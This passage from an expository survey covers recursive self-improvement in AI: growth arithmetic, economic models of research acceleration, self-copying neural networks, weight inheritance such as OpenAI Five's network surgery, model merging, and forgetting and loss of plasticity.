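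The theorem is also less of a concern for systems that change only their weights. A network with 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 24 billion possible states, so its VC dimension is at most 24 billion, whatever values the system writes into the weights. The risk arises when a system can add weights, memory or code without limit. Even for a fixed network, the theorem's guarantee may require far more examples than are available. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, large networks often learn well from much less data than such worst-case results require.

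The system must not be able to change its rule for accepting modifications, except in ways that preserve the limit. Otherwise, it could raise its utility by weakening the rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not solve the problem of protecting this rule.

### Gains that compound

Suppose a system's first round of improvement gains 10 points on a scale with no maximum, and each later round gains half as much as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which approaches 20 points but never passes it. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, the total approaches g / (1 − r) when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more.

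| Size of later gains | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 10 divided by the number of the round | 22.8 | 29.3 | None |
| Always 10 | 50 | 100 | None |
| 10% more than the previous gain | 61.1 | 159.4 | None |

The second row shows that shrinking gains can still add up without limit if they shrink slowly enough. This is of little practical use, since reaching 100 points would take 12,367 rounds. The length of each round also matters. Suppose every round gains 10 points. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, though no physical system could follow it all the way.

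Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar reasoning to AI research. They ask how much faster researchers discover improvements when AI training methods become 1% more efficient, if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. If discovery speeds up by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it speeds up by exactly 1%, progress continues at a constant percentage rate, and if it speeds up by less, that rate falls.

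Improvement can continue even as its percentage growth rate falls. For example, if the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of efficiency, efficiency might rise from 1 to 36 in ten years and to 121 in twenty. This progress would continue indefinitely without becoming explosive. Continued improvement therefore requires weaker conditions than explosive improvement, and evidence against an explosion is not evidence that improvement will stop.

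The same paper roughly estimates how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity boost from AI after the company's models had gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

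Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related condition by a different route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

R = (boost to later research × share of the boost that reaches the next system) / rate at which further progress gets harder

Suppose an advance could make later research 12% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and deployment, and the same advance makes the next one 8% harder. Then R, the ratio of the surviving gain to the added difficulty, is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect of the advance fades over successive generations. If R were above 1, the effect would grow. Burtsev notes that fast progress does not prove that R is above 1, because more people and computing power can also produce it. R may also not stay above 1, since the remaining problems may get harder.

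Bottlenecks can have the same effect. If training involves two steps that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this produces a growth spurt that ends unless AI starts improving the other step too. Shortages of computing power and experiments could be such bottlenecks at AI companies.

### Telling recursive improvement from repeated improvement

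The idea of machines designing better machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with later developing it into recursive self-improvement. A higher score alone doesn't show that a system has become better at improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September survey with the same main title as the July one, therefore uses three criteria to separate recursive improvement from repeated optimisation: gains on tasks, retention of earlier abilities, and better procedures for making updates. A system could meet the first two for many rounds without changing its update procedure.

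Testing the third criterion requires a controlled comparison. Suppose an updating procedure raises a model's score from 50 to 60, and an altered procedure then raises it from 60 to 65. The second gain is smaller, but the procedure may still have improved, since going beyond 60 may be harder. Researchers can test this by applying both procedures to the original model. If the old one again reaches 60 and the new one reaches 64 with the same data and computing budget, the procedure has improved. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) includes this comparison in its definition and requires the advantage to hold across different tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts a successor as improved if it achieves a comparable further improvement with less work.

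Such a comparison may still not show why the new procedure does better. The system may have collected more knowledge about past failures, or it may have changed how it uses that knowledge. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control that keeps the improver but withholds its acquired knowledge.

Wu and colleagues conclude that, by these standards, existing systems can retain useful changes and in limited settings have become better at producing the next ones, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run also suggested. The survey finds no proof that improvement is unrestricted or reliably accelerates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a few successful generations could not prove this, because later gains may differ in size and in the time and resources they take. In the table above, halving gains and slowly shrinking ones differ by only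 3.4 points after five rounds, but only the halving gains have a ceiling.

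## Experiments on small networks that copy themselves

Since 2018, researchers have trained small networks to reproduce their own weights. The copies contain errors, unlike those in Norton's hand-designed construction, and much of the later research is about their effects. Errors can ruin a line of copies within a few generations, but they can also provide the mutations that evolution needs.

### How a network can output its own weights

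A network can't output all its weights at once. If its last layer takes in 100 numbers and outputs 1,000, that layer alone has 100,000 weights, and each additional output would add 100 more. Chang and Lipson therefore had their network output one weight at a time. Given the position of a weight, the network outputs an estimate of that weight. Running it once for every position gives a complete copy.

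Chang and Lipson represented each weight's position with a one-hot code, a list with one entry per weight in which a single entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Their network had 20,100 weights to copy, so the list had 20,100 entries. A plain number does not work well as the position because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Positions 5,000 and 5,001 would get nearly the same estimate even if the two weights were very different.

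The network first multiplies the list of 20,100 entries by a table of 2.01 million numbers, which reduces the list to 100 numbers. If the numbers in the table were also weights to be copied, each would need its own entry in the list, and the longer list would need a table of more than 200 million numbers. Chang and Lipson avoided this by filling the table with fixed random numbers and leaving them out of the copy. In effect, the table gives each weight a random label of 100 numbers, and the rest of the network learns which weight belongs to which label.

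So the quine reproduces only about 1% of the numbers it uses, and whoever builds an offspring has to supply the same table again. The table is a little like Norton's outer network, which runs the copies but is never copied itself.

### Training the quine

The loss is the sum of the squared copying errors:

loss = sum over all positions c of (output for c − weight at c)²

For a network with two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and outputs of 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Dividing the loss by the number of weights and taking the square root gives a typical error per weight, which is 0.22 here.

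Gradient training is harder for a quine than for most networks because its weights are also its training targets, so every step changes the targets. Chang and Lipson kept the targets fixed during each full pass through the weight positions, then replaced them with the new weights. The gradient therefore left out each step's effect on the targets, which may be why some standard training methods made the copying worse. The loss rose with Adagrad and diverged with RMSprop. Adamax worked best, cutting the loss to about a third of its starting value in 100 passes.

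The experiments also used hill-climbing, which adds small random numbers to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. This method needs no gradients, but it took about 5,000 passes to match what basic gradient descent achieved in 10.

Chang and Lipson got their best result from a method they call regeneration, in which the network estimates all its weights and the estimates then replace the weights. They alternated this replacement with a single training pass using Adamax, and the loss was lowest after ten rounds.

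| Stage | Loss | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | √(90.16 / 20,100) = 0.067 |
| After 100 passes of Adamax | 32.10 | √(32.10 / 20,100) = 0.040 |
| After ten rounds of regeneration and Adamax | 0.86 | √(0.86 / 20,100) = 0.0065 |

The untrained network already had a small error because networks normally start with small weights and produce small outputs. Training with Adamax alone reduced the typical error by only 40%, and Chang and Lipson questioned whether their result should be called a quine. Regeneration reduced the error tenfold.

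Regeneration without the training pass is useless, because it quickly drives all the weights to zero. A network with only zero weights outputs zero for every position, so it copies itself perfectly but can do nothing else. If a network's estimates were always 90% of its true weights, 50 regenerations would shrink the weights to about 0.5% of their original values.

Shrinking also makes the figure of 0.86 harder to interpret. Halving every weight and output would cut the loss to a quarter without making the copy more accurate relative to the weights. Chang and Lipson noticed that regeneration shrinks weights. They judged from a picture of the final network that its weights were about as large as a normal network's, so the solution was probably not just a near-zero network.

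The method would need a lot of computation and memory at the size of a language model. Each regeneration takes one forward pass per weight, so a model with 1.5 billion weights would need 1.5 billion passes to copy itself once. The one-hot list would have 1.5 billion entries, and reducing it to even 1,000 numbers would take a fixed table of 1.5 trillion numbers.

### Copying alongside a useful task

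Chang and Lipson next trained a quine with 21,100 weights to recognise handwritten digits as well as copy its own weights. Its trainable layers received 100 numbers, half from the position code and half from the picture. It classified 90.41% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, compared with 96.33% for a network of the same design that only had to classify.

The copying also deteriorated. Its error fell during the first few passes and then rose as classification improved, even though the training loss included both tasks. With further training, the classification loss levelled off while the copying loss kept growing. Chang and Lipson concluded that gradient training favours the specialised task at the expense of copying, and they compared this to how starving animals' bodies put survival before reproduction. Copying may also have worsened because each step that improves classification changes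 the weights, making previously accurate estimates of them wrong.

Chang and Lipson hoped for continual improvement through natural selection but did not test it. Selection needs a population whose members differ and pass on their differences, and they trained networks one at a time. Their digit experiment suggests that networks selected only for recognising digits would tend to lose the ability to copy themselves over generations, unless poor copying also reduced their number of offspring.

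### Networks that receive their weights as input

Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Replication in Neural Networks*, studied several kinds of self-copying network. In the design that later work adopted, the network receives four numbers for each weight: its current value, its layer, the unit it leads into and its place among that unit's inputs. The network then outputs a new value for the weight. Doing this for every weight, which is called self-application, produces a new network of the same shape. The original network is a fixpoint if self-application changes none of its weights by more than a chosen tolerance.

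This task is much easier than Chang and Lipson's because the right answer is one of the inputs. If a network passes its first input along a chain of three weights, all equal to 1, and every other weight is 0, its output always equals that input, so it copies itself exactly. It would also copy any other network of the same shape. Like von Neumann's copier, it duplicates whatever it receives, whereas Chang and Lipson's quine has to store information about its weights in those same weights. We therefore can't infer much about one design from the accuracy of the other.

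Even an exact copier of this kind can be fragile. Suppose an error changes one weight in the chain from 1 to 1.001. The network now multiplies everything it copies by 1.001, including all three weights in the chain. The next network has a multiplier of 1.001⁴, or about 1.004, and the one after that has a multiplier of 1.001¹⁶. After six self-applications the multiplier is about 60. If the error had changed the weight to 0.999 instead, the weights would have shrunk towards zero.

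*Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier findings that when a network with random weights is repeatedly applied to itself, its weights go to zero or grow without limit. But when Gabor and colleagues trained random networks by gradient descent to output their own weights, most became fixpoints with non-zero weights and reproduced every weight to within 0.0000001.

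Gabor's group also tested how well these fixpoints withstand noise. They disturbed a network slightly, applied it to itself repeatedly, and counted the rounds until its copies fell outside the tolerance and until its weights diverged. A longer study in 2022 estimated the regions of starting weights from which networks move towards particular fixpoints. A network can recover from more errors if the region around its fixpoint is large.

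Later experiments put such networks into "soups", populations in which they act on one another. In *Self-Adaptive Robustness of Applied Neural-Network-Soups* (Zorn, Altmann and colleagues, 2024), up to ten small networks also had to position themselves in a simulated three-dimensional space. One network could "attack" another by processing the other's weights and replacing them with the result. The population's weights and positions became stable when the networks could use their recent errors to adjust how often they acted. Much of this stability came from training, which repaired the damage from attacks, since self-application alone does not produce stable copiers with non-zero weights.

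### Networks built from self-copying parts

Copying doesn't always conflict with other tasks. In *Goals for Self-Replicating Neural Networks*, Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2021) found that a second task could complement self-copying and even make it more stable. Their second tasks were basic arithmetic, and copying in their design is also simple arithmetic because the network only has to pass on a number. Chang and Lipson may have seen a conflict because their network had to recognise digits, which uses the weights quite differently from copying.

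Organism networks provide some support for this explanation. An organism network is structured like an ordinary network, but each of its weights is replaced by a small network. This small network has to multiply its input by a fixed number, as a weight would, and also reproduce its own weights. Illium and colleagues alternated between training the two abilities, because training one first and then the other badly disturbed what the networks had already learned.

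When the task was to add two numbers, all the small networks could learn to copy themselves while the organism learned to add. They also remained accurate through more rounds of self-application than networks trained individually, and on average withstood noise better than exact copiers built by hand. When the task was to recognise digits in pictures of 15 by 15 pixels, the small networks specialised, with some mainly copying themselves and others doing the classification. When Illium and colleagues removed the specialised copiers, the organism kept almost all of its accuracy.

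The removed networks contributed little to recognising digits, so copying at best did no harm there. In the addition experiment, the researchers also replaced each small network with the single number it had learned to multiply by. An ordinary network with these numbers as its weights gave almost exactly the same answers, although the organism had used many times more weights. Illium and colleagues acknowledge that organism networks train less efficiently than standard ones.

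### Offspring that can have offspring

Evolution requires copies that work and can themselves produce working copies. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes how descendants of neural network quines lose the ability to perform their second task because errors build up over generations. This loss is sometimes called infertility.

Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev addressed it in *Recursively Fertile Self-replicating Neural Agents* (2021). They trained networks on slightly disturbed versions of their own weights, with the undisturbed weights as the target. The parent then corrects small errors instead of passing them on. For example, if each generation halves the deviation from the original, a deviation of 0.1 falls to 0.05 in the child and about 0.0001 after ten generations. In the chain of three weights, by contrast, small deviations grew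 about fourfold with each copy.

This was possible because the networks learned to correct errors from noise added during training, and because part of each network stayed fixed and passed unchanged to every descendant. In a 2023 review of a related paper, Randazzo wrote that neural network quines diverge by nature and that little can be done about it without both the noise and the fixed part. As with Chang and Lipson's random table, the fixed part means that the network does not produce the whole of its offspring.

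Error correction also hinders evolution. The network corrects every small deviation, including any that would have improved its offspring, which leaves no variation for selection to act on. Randazzo and colleagues therefore trained some networks to vary in particular ways. One family produced pictures of flowers in an almost unlimited range of colours, "but still always flowers", as Randazzo wrote in the review, where he called the results "very much 'bounded'". The researchers had chosen the kinds of variation during training, so the networks could not produce a new kind on their own.

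### Programs that train their own successors

Samuel Schmidgall, who objected in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that quines depend on outside machinery, proposed reproducing the training program instead of the weights:

1. The program reads its own text into memory and builds a small network with random weights.
2. It trains the network to output this text one character at a time.
3. When the output matches the text, the program writes the output to a new file and runs it.
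4. The new program builds its own network, again with random weights.

This partly answers the objection, because the copy includes the instructions for training. But the program still needs a computer, an operating system and software to run its code. It also starts with a perfect copy of its own text, which it uses to check the network's output, and it could save that copy to a file instead. Schmidgall saw other uses for neural replication, such as studying evolution or repairing damaged programs, and warned that it could produce malware that is hard to detect.

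In his evolution experiment, every program produced two offspring with random changes to the learning rate (the step size of the training) and the sizes of several parts of the network. At most 16 programs could run at once. When there were too many, a supervising program stopped the oldest instead of ranking them by a score. A program that trained too slowly was therefore likely to be stopped before it had offspring.

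The average time a program needed to copy itself fell from 175 to 41 seconds over a run of 500 programs. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the number of hidden units from 16 to an average of 31.

The training procedure improved here, much as it would in the one-weight network if something raised its step size. Successors learned faster even though they inherited no trained weights. But they learned only to reproduce a text, and an engineer could have found a better learning rate by trying a few values. The method for producing mutations stayed the same, so there was no reason for later improvements to come faster. Schmidgall notes that the programs' basic behaviour could not change, because the mutations affected only a fixed set of numbers.

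### Six thousand generations of copying errors

The longest of these experiments used "self-replicating artificial neural networks", or SeRANNs. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, wanted a model of evolution in which mutations arise from the organism's own copying mistakes, rather than from a rule written by the researcher. Each network has a genotype, a string of 100 bits that describes its design. A generation works as follows:

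1. A separate network, which never changes, translates each genotype into Python code. The code specifies the layers and some training settings, but no weights.
2. The new network starts with random weights and trains on 57,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 57,000 artificial genotypes. It learns to name the digits and to output any genotype it receives.
3. It then classifies 3,000 new pictures and outputs copies of its own genotype.
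4. Networks that classify more accurately have more offspring on average. Each offspring receives one of the copied genotypes, with any errors in it. Offspring whose code doesn't run are discarded.

Networks that copy themselves poorly therefore leave fewer surviving offspring, so selection favours good copying. Chang and Lipson trained their digit-recognising quine without this pressure.

Shvartzman and Ram started with 1,000 identical networks and ran the main experiment for 6,000 generations. At first, each copy contained between two and seven errors on average. By the last 500 generations, the average was 0.04, or one error in every 25 copies. One setting in the code divides training effort between classification and copying. The original networks put too much into classification, and mutations that moved effort to copying spread through the population. Some later mutations reduced copying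 errors by up to 13% while lowering classification accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A mutation in generation 805 shows how closely the two tasks were connected. It moved one layer from copying to classification, which raised accuracy from 93% to 96%. But copying errors rose from less than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only about 6% of the mutant's offspring had working code, compared with more than 99% of its parent's. One surviving offspring happened to have six more mutations that together reversed the change to the layer. Its accuracy was 94%, so it kept some of the gain, and three of its new mutations later spread to the whole population.

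The networks also showed other features of biological evolution. Harmful mutations became less likely to be lethal, because selection favoured designs that still worked after small changes. The effect of one mutation often depended on which others were present. Copying errors became 2.3 times as frequent when Shvartzman and Ram showed the networks random images instead of digits.

Evolution did not speed up in this experiment. Thirteen mutations became established across the whole population in the first 270 generations. Eleven more did so after generation 1,350, four of them quickly and the other seven about once every 585 generations. Counting mutations is a rough measure because their effects differ in size, but the pattern resembles that of a system that has already made its easiest improvements. Better copying also left fewer mutations for selection to act on.

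In SeRANN, offspring inherit their parents' design but not what their parents learned. Every network starts from random weights and learns the digits anew, so two networks with the same genotype can end up with different weights. The run required training about six million networks. At an average of 17.5 minutes per generation on eight graphics processors, 6,000 generations take about 73 days. SeRANN shows that copying errors can drive evolution without a mutation rule written by a researcher, but it is not evidence that a network can improve without retraining from scratch. Other evolutionary methods do let offspring inherit trained weights.

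### Networks that generate their own mutations

Pedersen and colleagues went back to inheriting weights, but their networks generate the mutations instead of copying the weights. The process does not use gradients.

Each member of the population is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for a network. One part produces the weights of a small controller that performs a task, and another part produces changes to the hypernetwork's own weights. To make an offspring, the computer copies the parent exactly and adds the changes that the parent generated. The part that generates the changes ends in a layer of fixed random numbers, because a layer of ordinary weights would have more weights to change than it has outputs. The same problem led Chang and Lipson to use their random table.

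The changes are random, with an average of zero before the final layer, so the network cannot aim them at an improvement. It controls only their likely size in different parts of itself. Offspring inherit the weights that set these sizes, and these weights can also mutate, so selection can favour networks that mutate more when conditions change and less once they have found a good solution. A small amount of constant noise keeps variation from stopping completely.

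In the main test, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. In each generation, the ten best of 30 networks survived and produced two offspring each. After 600 generations, Pedersen and colleagues swapped left and right, which made the controller's old behaviour exactly wrong, and after 1,000 generations they swapped them back. The best networks regained a perfect score after both changes in all ten runs, usually within a few generations. Five other evolutionary methods also solved the original task, but none recovered consistently from both changes. Variation in the population rose soon after each swap, as the method was designed to allow.

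The results do not show which feature made the difference. Two of the other methods also adapted their mutation rates during the run, so evolving mutation rates are not enough by themselves. The new method may have done better because it changed a hypernetwork that produces the controller's weights, while the other methods changed those weights directly. In the harder task of landing a simulated spacecraft, the hypernetworks again recovered from both changes in all three runs, this time with a population of 300.

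A third test measured more directly whether the networks could keep improving, rather than just recover an old score. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk under rules that did not change. Standing still earns about 1,000 points and the highest possible score is around 4,000. After 1,000 generations the best networks scored above 2,000 and were still improving. Once a population got past standing still, its variation fell sharply, which concentrated the search around the better solution.

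These networks therefore changed their weights, passed them on and improved for many generations without starting again from random values. An outside program still copied the networks, scored them and decided which ones survived. Their mutation sizes adapted to the situation, but it is less clear whether the networks became better at improving, because Pedersen and colleagues did not compare the early and evolved mutation settings on the same starting network.

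The method also scales poorly. Generating changes with a network takes much more computation than drawing random numbers, and the hypernetwork grows quickly with the size of the network it controls. The controllers in these tests had at most three hidden layers of 32 units. Pedersen and colleagues suggest slowing the hypernetwork's growth by replacing another of its layers with fixed random numbers, but less of it could then evolve.

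## Passing trained weights to a successor instead of starting again

In nearly all practical cases, an ordinary program outside the network passes on the trained weights. It reads them from a checkpoint, copies them into the new network and starts the next round of training. It can also enlarge, select or mix the weights during the transfer. The successor then starts with what its predecessor learned, unlike the offspring in SeRANN, which inherited only a design.

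### Making a trained network larger

A larger network has weights that the smaller one lacked, and setting them randomly would disturb its output. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to set them so that the larger network at first computes the same function as the smaller one.

Suppose one unit multiplies its input x by 2 and replaces a negative result with zero, and the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 3. For x = 1, the unit outputs 2 and the network outputs 6. A program can split this unit in two as follows:

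1. It adds a second unit with the same incoming weight, so both units output 2.
2. It divides the outgoing weight of 3 between them, so each unit has an outgoing weight of 1.5.

The network now outputs 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 6, and it gives the same output as the old network for every other x too. But the two units would get the same gradient at every step and stay identical, so the extra one would be useless. The program therefore usually adds a little noise. Changing one incoming weight to 2.01 makes the output 6.015, which is slightly off, but the units can now learn different things. To make a network deeper, the program inserts a layer that at first passes its inputs on unchanged.

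Chen and colleagues widened an image-recognition network that had, in most layers, about 30% of the weights of the full-sized version. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a full-sized network trained from random weights, but sooner.

The method is still a standard point of comparison for language models. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses it as the main baseline because an earlier evaluation found it the strongest of the widening methods compared. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), which enlarges models that send each token through only some of their parts, found that widening lowers accuracy less than adding layers does. However, a widened model that starts with the same output as the original won't necessarily perform best after further training. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) treats the choice between ways of widening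 as a separate problem, especially when only a little further training is possible. The benefit also levels off if the smaller model has already trained for very long, as the title of *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) indicates.

### Copying the best members of a population

Population-based training uses inheritance to improve training settings during a run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 networks side by side, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. At intervals, a program ranked the networks. In one version, it replaced the weights and settings of each network in the bottom 20% with those of a network from the top 20%. It multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continued.

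The comparison was a random search with the same number of networks and training steps. The average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of three-dimensional maze and puzzle games, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. The gain in the strategy game StarCraft II was smaller, from 36% to 39%. Copying the weights alone helped somewhat, but copying both weights and settings worked best. The settings from the end of a run did less well when the researchers used them from the beginning, so much of the benefit came from changing them during training.

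This resembles changing the step size in the one-weight network. The population's training procedure improved as weights passed from one network to another, but the rule for changing the settings stayed the same, and it favoured quick gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of the run. A network that lowers it early may score better for a while and be copied across the population, even though a higher rate would have led to a better final result.

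### Merging trained models

A developer can also combine several trained models into one without computing gradients. The usual method starts with models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base model. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in a version fine-tuned on mathematics and 0.9 in one fine-tuned on Japanese. The differences from the base are 0.4 and −0.1. If the developer adds half of the first difference and all of the second to the base weight, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The coefficients, here 0.5 and 1, might be the same for every weight or differ from layer to layer.

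Bad coefficients can ruin both skills, for example when one model has raised a weight that another has lowered. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, therefore used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ones. It tries many combinations, tests each merged model and builds new combinations from the better ones. The algorithm can also assemble a network from unchanged layers of different models that need not share a base. The resulting model with 7 billion weights could solve mathematics problems in Japanese and outscored some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion on standard tests. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a search that needs less computation and combined an English mathematics model with Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese ones. On translated school mathematics, the merged models beat both source models by 10–20%. According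 to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a statistical search that only has to choose the mixing proportions can find coefficients comparable to those from evolution in far fewer trials.

For improvement to continue, the merged models would have to become parents themselves. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten specialists fine-tuned from one model with 1.5 billion weights. After each round, the ten best mixtures became the parents for the next. The final models beat the best single specialist on six of eight held-out tests. In school mathematics, the score was 43.4%, compared with 32.5% for the best specialist and 15.5% for the base model. On a harder general-knowledge test, part of the apparent progress came from fitting the problems used in the search. The best mixture scored 42.9% on those problems but 22.4% on the held-out ones, slightly below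 the best specialist's 23.2%.

Further rounds of this method will run out of new mixtures, because every descendant is the base model plus some combination of the ten original differences. Unless someone trains new specialists, the search can adjust only ten numbers, however many generations it runs.

Random mutations would remove this limit, and they work in small networks. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) evolved networks of 19,210 weights from random starting values to recognise handwritten digits. Their program merged pairs of networks, added noise and kept a child if it beat the worst member of the archive. It favoured pairs in which one parent did well where the other failed. It also rewarded networks for solving examples that few others could solve, because merging soon makes a population uniform. Abrantes and colleagues left out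 the noise when they started from trained networks, since random mutations don't help large models, and the results were worse. Merging thus takes little compute to combine skills that training has already produced, though a child may also inherit a parent's unwanted traits.

### OpenAI Five: ten months on one set of weights

The fullest public comparison between inheriting weights and starting again comes from OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Games last about 45 minutes, and the system chose about 20,000 actions in each. It learned by playing against itself, with gradient steps that made rewarded actions more likely (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

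The run began with random weights on June 30, 2018. Over the next ten months, the team changed the network, the information it received and the actions it could take, while the game's publisher released new versions with different rules. Starting again after each change would have been too slow and expensive, so the team adapted the trained weights to the new design, a process it called surgery. It performed more than twenty surgeries and gave up on many others.

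The method depended on the change:

- **New information.** When the network received an extra input, such as the time until certain creatures would appear, the team set the new input's weights to zero. The output stayed the same, and gradient steps later raised or lowered those weights if the input was useful.
- **More units.** In ordinary layers, new units got random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. This also left the output unchanged, and the random values kept the units from being identical.
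- **A larger memory.** In August 2018, the team doubled the part of the network that carries information from one moment to the next, and the total rose from 44 million to 157 million weights. This part feeds back into itself, so zeros would have left the new units identical. The team used small random values instead, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill.
- **New actions and rules.** The old network often played well enough under new rules to adapt. Where possible, the team introduced a change in a few training games at first and gradually extended it to all of them. If the system's skill fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

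Exact surgery made it hard to remove anything. Some inputs became obsolete, but the network still had weights for them, so the team kept the inputs and set them to constant values.

On April 13, 2019, the system beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. Its developers had moved it to a new version of the game only eight days earlier. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those its opponents abandoned.

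The team then trained a second system, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final network design and game version from the start and needed no surgery.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
| Duration | 10 months, including 180 days of training | About 2 months |
| Computing power for gradient steps | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days before the match | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
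| Games won when the final versions met | Under 2% | Over 98% |

A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in one day at a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second. The figures leave out the computers that played the training games, which made up much of the cost. On this measure, the fresh run used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and produced a much stronger player. The new player was still improving when the team stopped the run, while OpenAI Five had levelled off.

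Inheritance saved time while the design was changing. If the team had trained from scratch for two months after each of twenty changes, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The gradient steps would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly four times as much as the real run. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, because a team that had to start again each time would have made fewer changes. But some features matter only to a strong player, and the team could test them only because it always had a strong player available.

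The comparison does not isolate the harm done by old weights, because Rerun also had a better schedule of training settings and lost no time to failed experiments. The team had worked out that schedule during the long first run, and Rerun couldn't have existed without the design that run produced.

OpenAI Five's weights seem to have kept traces of its training history. They included 128 learned numbers from an abandoned experiment. When a team member replaced these with zeros, the new version won about 55% of games against the old one, though random changes to the same numbers always made it worse. In another case, the history may have helped. The fresh run's skill sometimes declined when it could buy a certain powerful item, which hadn't happened in the original run. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original run avoided the problem because the item became available late in training,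 after the network had learned to play for the team's reward.

This evidence comes from one pair of runs in one game, and people decided on every change. It shows that a developer can carry weights through many redesigns without losing skill, but that the result may still be worse than a network trained from scratch with the final design. Repeated experiments on smaller networks could measure how often that happens.

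### Forgetting old tasks

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, can happen even when one set of weights would solve both the old task and the new one. For example, a network might multiply each of its two inputs by a weight and add the results. With both weights equal to 1, it has learned its old task, which is to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). The new task is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Gradient descent raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second input is zero. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both, but the training included no example of the old task, so nothing moved the second weight to −1.

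The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes some of the old material into each new round of training. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 work on in-cell learning, a language model kept 19.3% of what it had learned in its first update after five later updates. With rehearsal, it kept 84.8%. The developer has to store the old material and spend training time on it.

### Losing the ability to learn

Rehearsal does not solve a second problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things whether or not it remembers the old ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as more fundamental.

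To measure this, the researchers gave an image-recognition network 2,000 tasks in a row. Each task was to learn to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 pictures. The tasks did not get harder on average, but the network's accuracy on new pictures fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a simple linear model's. Accuracy fell similarly with many different step sizes and network designs.

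The full study, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), directly compares continued training with starting again. A larger network began with five classes of picture and received five more at a time, until it had 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting played little part. At first it did better than a network trained from random weights on the same classes, so the inherited weights helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 it was 5% less accurate.

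The decline was worse in a simulated robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, though nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps it failed at every attempt. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and the weights had kept growing. The robot used the same learning algorithm as OpenAI Five, so loss of plasticity may be one reason OpenAI Five levelled off. Berner and colleagues did not test for it.

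### The penalty for starting with old weights

Starting from old weights can harm a network after a single handover. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, and compared them with networks trained on the whole set from random weights.

| Pictures and model | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from old weights |
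|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object, 18-layer network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 100 kinds of object, 18-layer network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, 18-layer network | 93.6% | 93.5% |
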